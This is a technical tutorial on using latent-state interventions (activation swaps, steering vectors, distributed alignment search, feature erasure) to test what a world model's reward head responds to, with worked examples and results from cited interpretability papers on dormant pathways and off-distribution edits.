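*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies this idea to a language model that reasons through a series of internal vectors before it answers. The experiment swapped the model's internal state between two prompts with different correct answers, one position at a time. A swap at the start of the series changed the answer in 98.7% of cases and turned it into the answer for the prompt that supplied the new state in 90.1%. By the fifth vector, a swap produced that prompt's answer in only 0.5% of cases, so the later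 positions no longer determined the answer.

Recording both figures is good practice for a reward head too. An edit that only disrupts the head may change its prediction, but is unlikely to make the prediction match the source's value repeatedly.

The method needs only matched pairs. If the swap moves the prediction to the source's value, the tester may conclude that the latent state at that step contains whatever makes the two predictions differ. When the pair differs in both the coin and the wall, the tester cannot tell from the swap which one caused the change.

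### Shifting along a difference of means

To change the coin and leave the wall alone, the tester needs to know how the latent state represents the coin. A simple estimate is the average latent state with the coin minus the average without it. Calling this vector $d$, the edit is

$$s' = s + \alpha d$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the state moves by the average gap between the two groups, and with $\alpha = -1$ it moves the other way.

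The choice of states to average is critical. Suppose the coin adds a vector $u$ to the latent state and the wall adds a vector $v$, so that $s = Cu + Wv$, with $u$ and $v$ perpendicular and of length 1. The head is one of the earlier family, $g(s) = 10[a\,(u\cdot s) + (1-a)(v\cdot s)]$. In ordinary play the coin and the wall always occur together, so the difference of means is $u + v$. Adding it to a state with neither feature inserts both:

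| Vector added | Head with $a = 1$ | Head with $a = 0.5$ | Head with $a = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u + v$, from ordinary play | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $u$, from edited levels | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| $v$, from edited levels | 0 | 5 | 10 |

A tester who took her direction from ordinary play would therefore "confirm" that every head responds to the coin. She has to build the four cells with environment edits first and then average the latent states within each cell. With $\bar s_{CW}$ for the average in a cell, the coin's direction has the same form as its main effect:

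$$d_C = \tfrac12\left[(\bar s_{11} - \bar s_{01}) + (\bar s_{10} - \bar s_{00})\right]$$

In the example this equals $u$. Latent edits thus add to environment edits and cannot replace them.

A related method takes the direction from a probe, a small model trained to read a feature off the latent state. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applies this method to IRIS, a world model that divides each game image into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones. In Breakout, linear probes could read the paddle's position almost perfectly and the ball's horizontal position fairly well. Zhang then shifted the internal state along each probe's weights and found that longer shifts changed the predicted tokens more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

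This is fairly weak evidence. Longer shifts in almost any direction should change a network's output more, and the paper describes no shift along a random direction for comparison. The measure of change also has no sign, so it can't show that moving the ball's representation to the right moved the predicted ball to the right. A shift along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as a shift of the same length along the ball's, which Zhang interprets as greater reliance on the paddle. But a shift of that length could be modest for one feature and extreme for the other.

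Under a stricter standard, adding $d_C$ at a plain stretch of ground should raise a coin-keyed head's prediction by about 10, and subtracting it at a coin should lower the prediction by about 10, while a random vector of the same length should do neither. If this happens, the tester may conclude that the head's prediction depends on the latent state's position along $d_C$. The vector may still encode other features that accompany the coin in all the edited levels, such as a glow the game draws around it.

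### Swapping only some directions

A shift adds the same vector to every state, whatever the state already contains. The subspace swap copies the source's own values instead, but only along chosen directions:

$$s' = s + PP^{\top}(s_{\text{source}} - s)$$

The columns of $P$ are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Multiplying the difference by $P^{\top}$ measures it along those directions, and multiplying by $P$ turns the measurements back into a change to the latent state. The part of the state perpendicular to the chosen directions keeps its base value. If $P$ covers every direction, $PP^{\top}$ is the identity and the formula swaps the whole state.

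*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that transforms both states into new coordinates, copies some of the coordinates from one state to the other, and transforms the result back. When the transformation is a rotation, this is the same edit.

A small example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows why the directions matter. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons hold a mixture of the inputs, rotated by 20 degrees:

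$$n_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad n_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network outputs "true" when $n_1 + n_2$ exceeds 1.8. The base input $(0,1)$ gives neuron values $(-0.34,\ 0.94)$, which sum to 0.60, and the source input $(1,1)$ gives $(0.60,\ 1.28)$, which sum to 1.88. The network represents the first input across both neurons, along the direction $(0.94,\ 0.34)$. Replacing the base's component along this direction with the source's gives $(0.60,\ 1.28)$ and the correct output, "true". Copying only $n_1$ from the source gives a sum of $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the output stays "false", which could wrongly suggest that the network does not represent the first input.

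To find their directions, Liu and Chen collected 1,024 differences between edited and unedited latent states and took the few directions that account for most of the differences' total squared length. For a reward head, the same calculation on matched pairs with and without the coin would give $P$. These pairs must again come from edited levels.

A useful companion test swaps everything except the chosen directions. If the prediction follows the source when the tester swaps along $P$ and does not change when she swaps everything else, she can conclude that the head responds to the difference between the two inputs through those directions. The first result alone does not rule out a second copy of the same fact elsewhere in the latent state.

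### Learning the directions

Directions along which the latent state moves the most need not be the ones the head uses. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns $P$ from the effect of the swap itself:

1. The tester writes down a simple hypothesis about the computation, such as "the prediction is 10 if the player touches the coin and 0 otherwise".
2. She picks a base and a source, sets the hypothesis's coin variable to its value in the source, and works out what the prediction should then be. Call this label $c$.
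3. She performs the subspace swap on the network with the current $P$ and reads the head's output.
4. Gradient descent adjusts $P$ to make the output match the label, while all the network's own weights stay frozen.

As Grant and colleagues write it, the loss over $N$ swaps is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p\left(c^{(k)} \mid x^{(k)}, s'^{(k)}\right)$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the network's input and $s'^{(k)}$ the edited state. This is the same kind of loss that trained the reward head, with the hypothetical reward in place of the real one. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new swaps after which the network outputs the label. A perfect score for every variable, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the hypothesis and in the network. A reward head outputs a continuous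 number, so the tester also has to fix a tolerance in advance, for example within 1 of the label.

The original method requires choosing the number of directions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns both the directions and how many to use.

Edited levels are still needed when $P$ is learned. If every base and source comes from ordinary play, the coin and wall hypotheses produce identical labels, and the search can return the same directions for both. A source with only the coin separates them. The label under the coin hypothesis is then 10, but a head that responds to the wall outputs 0 for that source, so copying parts of the source should not normally produce 10. The search can still produce 10, and wrongly support the coin hypothesis, if the edit activates a dormant pathway, a route through the network that ordinary inputs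 never use.

Geiger and colleagues also found that a perfect score can be ambiguous. They trained a network to decide whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. Swapping the representation that supposedly encoded "implication" between the two words scored 100%, but they could split that representation into two, one for each word. The network stored the words, and the relation followed from them. "The player touches the coin" is also a relation, so directions that seem to represent touching might instead hold the player's position and the coin's position. The tester can find out by trying to swap each position separately.

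This method needs more data than the others here because it requires many pairs, a label for each, and a separate set for the final score. A high score supports a stronger conclusion than a shift does, namely that some part of the latent state affects the prediction the way the hypothesised variable would, at least for the kinds of pairs tested.

### Erasing a feature

Erasure removes a feature without substituting a value from another input. Liu and Chen list three methods: INLP, amnesic probing and LEACE. INLP fits a linear classifier for the feature, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats until no linear classifier can find the feature. LEACE reaches the same end in one calculation and disturbs the state as little as possible. In its simplest form, with $\bar s$ as the average state, erasure is

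$$s' = s - PP^{\top}(s - \bar s)$$

so every state gets the average value along the erased directions. In the two-vector example, erasing $v$ leaves a coin-keyed head's predictions intact. A wall-keyed head outputs the same number for every state, because all states now look equally close to having a wall.

Erasing a feature requires states labelled for that feature, and these must again come from levels where the coin and the wall occur separately. In ordinary play they occur together, so a classifier for the wall also detects the coin, and erasing one removes both. If the reward predictions collapse after a clean erasure, the head depends on linearly readable information about the feature. Otherwise, the head may still respond to the feature through a nonlinear code that the classifier could not find.

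### The stochastic part and the history-carrying part

In a recurrent world model, the tester also has to choose which part of the latent state to edit. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) sets out DreamerV3's equations:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

The memory $h_t$ carries the history, and the encoder $q$ samples the stochastic part $z_t$ from $h_t$ and the current image $x_t$. When the model imagines the future, it has no image, so it samples $\hat z_t$ from $h_t$ alone.

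Editing $z_t$ alone can miss some of the information about the coin that the head reads. The current image enters through $z_t$, but if the coin was in view one step earlier, $z_{t-1}$ encoded it and $h_t$ may still encode it. Suppose the head adds up evidence for the coin from both parts, 6 from $h$ and 4 from $z$. Removing the coin from $z$ lowers the prediction from 10 to 6, which looks like a partial response to the coin. If the head takes all its evidence from $h$, the prediction does not change, and the tester might wrongly report that the head ignores the coin.

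The effect of editing $h_t$ depends on when the tester does it. An edit made before the encoder runs also changes $z_t$, while a later edit changes only the $h_t$ input to the reward head. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* reports that the agent stores memory sparsely and acts on it through small subnetworks. That work studied behaviour, not reward prediction, but it gives some hope that a remembered coin occupies a small part of $h$.

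The safest first test edits both parts of the latent state together, then each one separately. DreamerV3 codes $z$ as a list of discrete choices, so a shift or subspace swap usually gives a $z$ that the encoder could never output. Replacing all of $z$ with the $z$ from another input avoids this problem.

### Retraining a head to read z alone

Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, trained a Dreamer-style world model on 872 human-piloted episodes of LunarLander, a game in which a small craft has to land gently on a pad. The model's $h$ has 256 numbers and its $z$ has 16. They then retrained the whole model with a reward head that reads only $z$, which removed the route through $h$ altogether.

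History is useful to the reward head in LunarLander because computing the reward requires two successive observations. Apart from fuel costs and the final step, the reward is a shaping term, $\phi(o_{t+1}) - \phi(o_t)$, where the potential $\phi$ is higher the closer to the landing pad, slower and more upright the lander is. A network given only the current observation and action explained 29% of the variation in reward. When it was also given the next observation, it explained 97%, with final steps excluded.

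The comparison used two types of graphics card and one random seed. It measured the return from a planner that uses the world model, and the table gives the average over the last ten saved versions of each model.

| Graphics card | Head reads $h$ and $z$ | Head reads $z$ only |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 157.6 | 124.1 |
| RTX 3080 | −31.9 | 15.1 |

On the first card, removing $h$ lowered the return. Smolyanskiy and Shock say this is consistent with the ordinary head having read part of the reward from history, but that the experiment does not show what it read there. On the second card, both models, including the one with the restricted head, had lost most of their earlier skill by the end of training. Changing the card moved the ordinary model's return by about 190 points, several times the effect of changing the head. Two pairs from one seed cannot establish how much a head depends on $h$.

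They also measured what share of the head's gradient lies in directions that the next 25 observations would reveal. This share was higher on both cards when the head read only $z$, rising from 0.221 to 0.280 on one and from 0.196 to 0.284 on the other. The share depends on how the model scales its latent values. When they removed the scaling and measured one pair again, the share was still higher for the head that read only $z$, but the difference was about half as large. Earlier versions of the paper claimed that this measure could predict when planning would collapse, but the current version withdraws that claim.

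A reward head that reads only $z$ is easier to test because it cannot bypass an edit to $z$ by reading $h$ directly. But it is a new head, so the result may not hold for the original one. History can also still affect it indirectly, since the encoder uses $h$ to compute $z$.

### Imagined states

A DreamerV3-style policy learns from rewards predicted in imagined states, many steps after the last real image. A head can behave well on states that include the current image and badly on imagined ones. In the LunarLander models, the true reward at a recorded crash was −100, and the head predicted about −80 when the state included the image of the crash. When the same crash was imagined 25 steps ahead, the head predicted only −7 to −10. In CoinRun, a test on observed states could show that the head responds to the coin even though the imagined rewards that train the policy hardly depend on it.

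To test imagined states, the tester edits the latent state once, lets the model run forward without images, and reads the head at each step. Liu and Chen show how demanding such a test can be. Their world model uses a latent state of 192 numbers to track two discs that move and collide in a box. They changed one disc's velocity at a chosen moment by adding a vector to the latent state, then let the model predict the next 12 steps with no further help. The edit had to produce the trajectory that the simulator gives for the changed velocity, and it had to do better than four kinds of control: no edit, a random vector of the same length, an edit aimed at the wrong disc, and an edit at the wrong time.

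Four was the smallest number of directions that passed among the sizes they tried. They then held the procedure fixed and repeated it on three newly trained models. Two passed in full, and the third failed on the trajectories without collisions. The random vector passed in none of them.

Edits to a disc's position failed, though without controls they would have looked successful. All three models tested met the basic accuracy criterion after the edit, but they also met it with no edit and with a random edit.

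Liu and Chen's model predicts positions and velocities and has no reward head, but their design can also be used to test one. Editing the latent state to place a coin a few tiles ahead of the player should make a head that responds to coins predict 10 on the imagined step when the player arrives, and close to 0 before that. Adding a random vector, a crate in the same place or a coin behind the player should not have this effect. Liu and Chen also checked first that their model could predict the changed future when the change appeared in an ordinary observation. The same check is essential in CoinRun. Their model was trained partly on edited trajectories, but a model trained only with coins beside walls may stop predicting a displaced coin correctly after a step or two. The edit would then fail because of the model's dynamics, not the reward head.

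The directions in $P$ do not stay valid as the model runs forward. *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), a follow-up on the same discs, measured how much of an edit remained in its original four directions. One step later, the share was between 0.8% and 13.7%. The edit persisted in four new directions, which captured 87% to 97% of it. Chen and Liu calculated these by carrying the old directions through the model's dynamics. A tester who inserts a coin at one step and tries to erase it three steps later with the same $P$ would probably remove very little.

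An agent can succeed at its task even when its imagined states are inaccurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, trained DreamerV3 and two other types of world model on three simple control tasks, with four seeds each. They compared the latent state that a model predicts $H$ steps ahead with the one it computes from the images that actually follow, and expressed the agreement as a percentage of variation explained. On CartPole, where the agent has to swing up a pole and balance it, a version of the model TD-MPC2 had 5% agreement at 30 steps but earned a reward of 865, nearly as much as the 878 earned by a version that was given the true state.

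They offer these results as counterexamples from deliberately simple tasks, and other world models may do better. A tester should therefore measure this agreement before relying on any imagined state. If agreement is already poor after five steps, then at step ten the head is predicting reward for a state that does not correspond to anything in the game.

### Editing the output instead

It may seem equally good to overwrite the head's predictions and watch what the agent does. The LunarLander planner makes clear why this answers another question. It samples 384 action sequences, imagines 25 steps of each, and scores them by

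$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{25} 0.97^{\,k-1}\left(0.2\,\hat r_{t+k} - 2.5\,\hat p_{t+k}\right)$$

where $\hat r_{t+k}$ is the head's prediction and $\hat p_{t+k}$ is the predicted probability that the episode ends. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones near them, and after four rounds carries out the first action of the best sequence.

Suppose the tester replaces every $\hat r_{t+k}$ with a value from her own reward map, which assigns 10 to an arbitrary spot and 0 everywhere else. The head $g$ no longer appears in the formula. The planner would choose the same actions whether $g$ responded to the coin, the wall or nothing, so the outcome gives no evidence about what $g$ responds to.

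The experiment tests how the planner uses reward. If the lander flies to the chosen spot, the planner follows predicted reward in that situation. If it does not, the spot may lie more than 25 steps away, or another term may outweigh the reward. With these weights, a predicted reward of 10 adds 2 to the score before discounting, and an end to the episode predicted with certainty subtracts 2.5, so the planner would avoid a spot where it expected the episode to end. To claim that an agent runs to the wall because its reward head responds to the wall, one needs to edit the head's input to test whether the head responds to the wall, and edit its output to test whether the agent follows the predicted reward.

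A DreamerV3 policy does not use the reward head to choose actions, so overwriting the head's predictions during play would not change its actions. The tester would have to overwrite them during imagined training and wait for the policy to change, and this would show only how the policy follows the rewards she supplied.

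## How latent edits give wrong answers, and the checks for each

A latent edit can raise the predicted reward by exactly the expected amount and still mislead the tester about what the head responds to. Two invented cases show how. Each has a latent state of only two numbers, and a prediction of 1 means the full reward for the coin.

### A coin direction that also moves the wall

In the first case the latent state is $(c, w)$, where $c$ records the coin and $w$ the wall. The head is

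$$\hat r = 0.05c + 0.95w$$

In ordinary play the state is (0, 0) on plain ground and (1, 1) at the end of a level, so the head correctly predicts 0 and 1. The tester subtracts the mean state without a coin from the mean state with one and gets (1, 1) as her coin direction. Adding this direction to the plain-ground state raises the prediction by 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.00. Changing $c$ alone would raise it by 0.05, so the edit overstates the coin's effect by a factor of 20.

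The usual controls don't detect this error. In a large latent state, a random vector of the same length would probably change the prediction very little, so the coin direction would look specific by comparison. The edited state, (1, 1), also occurs at the end of every completed level, so no measure of unfamiliarity would detect the edit.

A few displaced coins in the recordings hardly help. Suppose 2% of the states with a coin lack the wall, and the states without a coin never have it. The difference of means is then (1, 0.98), and the edit moves the prediction by 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.98. These recordings contain no states with a wall but no coin, so the tester has to create some with an environment edit. If she then averages the states within each of the four combinations of coin and wall and gives the combinations equal weight, she gets a difference of (1, 0) and the correct effect of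 0.05.

She can also detect the error without computing a new direction, by putting a coin on plain ground in the game itself. The head then predicts 0.05, whereas it predicted 1.00 after the latent edit. A gap this large means the latent edit did not reproduce what a coin does to the latent state.

### A coordinate that the encoder never fills

The same kind of gap can have a different cause. In the second case, the latent state is $(k, w)$ and the head is $\hat r = k + w$. Suppose the agent first trained on levels with displaced coins, where the encoder used $k$ to record the coin. It then trained for a long time on ordinary levels, and the encoder stopped using $k$, so $k$ is now 0 for every image. The head kept its old weight on $k$ because the gradient for that weight is the prediction error multiplied by $k$, which is zero when $k$ is 0.

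| Edit | Latent state | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Latent edit: set $k$ to 1 on plain ground | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Environment edit: coin without wall | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Environment edit: wall without coin | (0, 1) | 1 |

The latent edit shows that the head would respond to a coin if the latent state recorded one. The environment edits show that the agent's reward predictions follow the wall. Both results are correct, but only the environment edits show what the agent will predict when the coin has been moved.

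A head with hidden layers can react to an unused coordinate even without such a history. Its first-layer weights on $k$ start at random values, and training never changes them if $k$ is always 0. Setting $k$ to 1 adds those random values to the inputs of hidden units whose outgoing weights were trained, so the prediction could move in either direction.

To check for this, the tester can measure how much the edited coordinate or direction varies across the four cells. If it has the same value with and without the coin, moving it does not imitate a coin. A subspace swap along $k$ alone would do nothing, because $k$ is 0 in both the base and the source. But a swap along a direction that mixes $k$ with a number that does vary can still make $k$ nonzero.

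### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network of three hidden units. It takes a number $x$, computes the hidden state $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The output gets $x$ from the third unit. The first unit also varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it, so they call it disconnected. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would change the output if it were set to another value.

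A base input of 0 has hidden state (0, 0, 0), and a source input of 1 has hidden state (1, 0, 1). Swapping $h_1$ alone leaves the output at 0 because the output doesn't depend on $h_1$, and swapping $h_2$ alone leaves it at 0 because both states have the same value there. But swapping along the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally adds half of the difference in $h_1$ to each of the two units. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches the source's output even though the edit didn't change $h_3$, the unit that normally carries the signal.

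The same arithmetic can produce a false result about a reward head. Let the latent state be $(c, 0, w)$ and the head $2h_2 + h_3$, so the head responds only to the wall. With plain ground as the base and the coin beside the wall as the source, a swap along the mixed direction raises the prediction from 0 to 1, which looks like a response to the coin. If the source is instead a coin away from the wall, with latent state $(1, 0, 0)$, the head predicts 0 for the source, but the swap still gives 1. Pairs from ordinary play would not reveal this error.

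Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model. Each test sentence names two people, repeats one name as the giver of something, and stops where the recipient's name belongs. The correct name is the other person's. They used distributed alignment search to learn a direction in the hidden activations of one layer, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. For comparison, they also learned a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add their output. The percentages are the share of the model's preference for the correct name that each swap removed. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

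| What the swap replaced | Hidden activations of one layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the single layer, swapping everything slightly strengthened the correct answer, while swapping one direction removed almost half of the preference. The third row shows the check that Makelov and colleagues propose, which removes the part of the direction that the next weight matrix ignores and swaps along what remains. If the effect survives, that is evidence against a dormant pathway. In the single layer, most of the effect disappeared. The next matrix there maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so it ignores at least 2,304 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for disconnected directions.

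On a linear reward head, this check needs pairs from edited levels as well as ordinary pairs. A linear head multiplies the latent state by a single weight vector, so any part of the state perpendicular to that vector doesn't affect the output. Removing the perpendicular part of any direction leaves only the direction of the weight vector, and a swap along that always has the same effect as swapping the whole state. In the three-unit example, the check gives 1 with an ordinary pair, so the misleading direction passes, but it gives 0 with the coin-only source, so the direction fails.

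### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, published a reply in 2024. Tanyel and Ayvaz (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026) summarise it as an argument that such effects can still be meaningful. According to Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026), Wu, Geiger and colleagues also dispute how common such cases are in practice.

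Makelov and colleagues concede part of this for their small example. If one rotates the axes of the hidden layer, the mixed direction takes the place of the signal-carrying unit and the other two become a disconnected and a dormant one, so which direction counts as real depends on the choice of axes. They reply that in a real language model such a rotation would have to combine activations from different components. They also think nearly every layer of this kind between two communicating components contains a misleading direction, and they find it implausible that the model represents the feature in all of those layers.

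The two sides therefore still disagree about whether a direction that works partly through a disconnected component can fairly describe the network, and about how often misleading directions occur. The argument from separate components is weaker for a head that reads one latent vector, because there may be no separate components. But the tester can get evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of axes by editing the environment. The wall-keyed head in the example predicts 0 for a coin alone however she rotates the latent state, while the swap gives 1.

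### Edits that leave the natural range of states

A dormant unit is inactive on ordinary inputs, so an edit that activates it creates a state that ordinary inputs do not produce. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce such a state for almost any set of natural states. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The source $(r, 0)$ and the base $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of the source into the base gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance of $\sqrt2\, r \approx 1.41r$ from the centre.

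The general proof takes any list of values $t_1, \dots, t_d$ such that each value occurs in its own coordinate in some natural state. It starts with a state whose first coordinate is $t_1$, copies in $t_2$ from a state that has it, then $t_3$, and so on. If no swap leaves the natural set, the final state $(t_1, \dots, t_d)$ is also natural, so the set contains every combination of values that its coordinates can take. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes has this property. The theorem establishes that some swaps leave the set, but not how many.

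The theorem applies directly to the CoinRun test. In ordinary play, the values for coin and wall are always (0, 0) or (1, 1), but the tester wants (1, 0). Any edit that separates the two must produce a state that doesn't occur in ordinary play, so she cannot treat every such state as a mistake. A better reference set also includes the states that the encoder computes for levels edited in the game itself. If moving the coin in the game activates an unusual part of the head, the resulting prediction is real, because the agent would make it on such a level.

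Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless, for many claims, when it has no effect on later computation. If the next weight matrix $W$ maps a change $v$ to zero, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and $v$ changes nothing downstream. A departure is pernicious when it produces the expected output through a hidden pathway, or prepares a change of behaviour that appears only in other contexts. The harm depends on the claim being tested. An unusual route may not matter if the question is only whether an edit can control the output, but it does matter if the question is what the head normally responds to.

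One of their examples needs only a shift along a difference of means. Four numbers feed three hidden units, each of which outputs 0 for a negative input, and a positive total output means class A. The class A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the class B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third hidden unit outputs 0 for all four. The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B state gives a total of 0.5, all from the third unit. Adding it to the second gives 0.25 through the first unit, which class A states also use. The same vector thus produces the class A answer both times, but in the first case it does so through a unit that no class A state activates.

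Grant and colleagues suggest two safeguards, checking which units an edit switches on and projecting the edited state back onto the natural ones. In this example, the projection removes the class A decision, and they take this as confirmation that the hidden unit caused it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both edited states project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint of the two natural class A states, which has a total of 0. The projection therefore also rejects the second edit, which used no silent unit. Checking which units each edit switches on distinguishes the two edits correctly.

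A hidden pathway need not involve a silent unit. In another of their examples, a network computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4$$

and $h_1$ always equals $h_2$, so the first two terms cancel. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives $y = 1$ and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ from the source produces (1, 3, 1, 1) and $y = -1$, which matches the source exactly, although $h_3$ and $h_4$ did not change. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in practical models. For a reward head, the companion test of swapping everything except the chosen direction would be informative. Here it copies $h_1$, $h_3$ and $h_4$ and gives $y = 3 - 1 - 1 = 1$, the base's output. On these two swaps alone, $h_2$ passes as the sole carrier. Swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ together leaves $y$ at 1 and exposes the cancellation.

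### Planting a hidden pathway on purpose

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which edits work for the wrong reason, so Liu and Chen created cases with a known answer by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In one task, the models chose between verb forms (such as *are* after "The keys near the cabinet"). In another, they chose between *he* and *she*.

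Each planted unit measures the network's activity along one direction and outputs

$$a = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the activity, $u$ the direction, and the threshold $b$ lies slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the models' decisions do not change. An edit that pushes the activity past the threshold switches the unit on. Each configuration had 24 such units, and some of them pushed towards the answer that the edit was meant to produce.

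To label an edit, Liu and Chen ran it once with the pathways on and once with them off. If it produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, they counted it as a success by the wrong mechanism. They compared four kinds of pathway. The first used new units, the second drove a single existing neuron, and the third spread its effect over 64 existing neurons. The fourth spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its natural range, so that only the combination of values was unusual. They ran about 1.4 million edits.

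They then asked whether a test could pick out the wrong-mechanism successes among all successful edits. The score in the table is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. Each range covers the averages for the four models and two tasks.

| Test | Pathways visible in single neurons | Pathways within every neuron's range |
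|---|---|---|
| Distance from the edited state to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later neurons to their natural range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting later activity onto nearby natural states, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

An edited state's distance from natural states, measured at the edited site, fails to distinguish genuine successes from edits that succeed by the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, this check was worse than guessing for every model. The edits that succeeded by the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while genuine success often requires a larger edit. Two other, more elaborate measures at the edited site did well in some settings and badly in others.

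Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks downstream. It records the range of each later neuron over ordinary runs that give the same answer as the edited run. It then repeats the edited run and holds every neuron within its range. If $m$ is the model's margin in favour of its answer and $m_{\text{clamped}}$ is the margin for the same answer after clamping, the score of an edit is

$$\frac{\max(0,\; m - m_{\text{clamped}})}{\text{typical margin in ordinary runs}}$$

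Suppose a latent edit raises the reward head's prediction from 0 to 0.9, and clamping the head's hidden units to their ranges in ordinary runs reduces it to 0.2. Most of the response, 0.7 of the 0.9, then came from activity outside those ranges. The ordinary runs should include levels where the environment was edited and the head predicts a similar reward. Otherwise, clamping might suppress a genuine response to a displaced coin.

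The high scores in the middle column are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test directly measures what those pathways change. Liu and Chen treat them as a sanity check. Results are mixed in the last column, which is the harder test. Projecting first raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both tasks for the two Pythia models and on verbs for Qwen2.5-7B. On pronouns, the scores reached only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B. No test in the study reliably detects a pathway that uses an unusual combination of individually ordinary values.

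Distributed alignment search often found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways were visible in single neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on them. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual downstream activity cut the share of successes that depended on the pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not work when the search was barred from the directions carrying the genuine signal. That search succeeded less often, but 92% to 100% of its remaining successes still used the pathways.

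Planted pathways show what a test can detect but not how often such pathways arise naturally, so Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on the unmodified models. For the standard kinds of edit, at most 0.8% of successes lost more than a typical margin. This is some evidence that the problem is uncommon. However, the same criterion had detected at most 2.6% of planted pathways that stayed within natural ranges, so it would probably miss natural ones of that kind too.

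Qwen2.5-7B was an exception. When the search on the verb task had to avoid both the strongest direction and the direction it had found before, 49 of its 154 successes depended on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen call these 49 successes "candidates" because they could not confirm the mechanism without a planted pathway.

### When a part of the state has more effect than the whole

The single layer in GPT-2 had another odd feature, which is that swapping one direction did more than swapping everything. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain when this happens. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source's state and the base's, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. A small change $v$ to the state moves the output by about $w \cdot v$. If the tester splits $\Delta$ into two perpendicular parts, $v_1$ and $v_2$, then

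$$w \cdot v_1 + w \cdot v_2 = w \cdot \Delta$$

To first order, the effects of swapping each of the two parts separately add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other part moves the output in the opposite direction.

In their two-dimensional example, $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, so the whole swap has an effect of 1. A swap along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ moves the state by about (0.854, 0.354) and has an effect of 1.207. The remainder, (0.146, −0.354), has an effect of −0.207. The second coordinate is the same for both inputs, but the partial swap changes it and the remainder undoes that change. The extra 0.207 therefore does not come from anything in the source's state.

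For a swap along a single direction, the largest possible first-order effect is

$$\tfrac12\left(w \cdot \Delta + |w|\,|\Delta|\right)$$

Swapping only the component along the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$ has a positive effect even if $w$ and $\Delta$ are perpendicular and swapping the whole latent does nothing. For example, with $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$, the effect along the halfway direction is 0.5. A dormant pathway has the same geometry. A training objective that rewards a larger effect pushes the search towards such directions.

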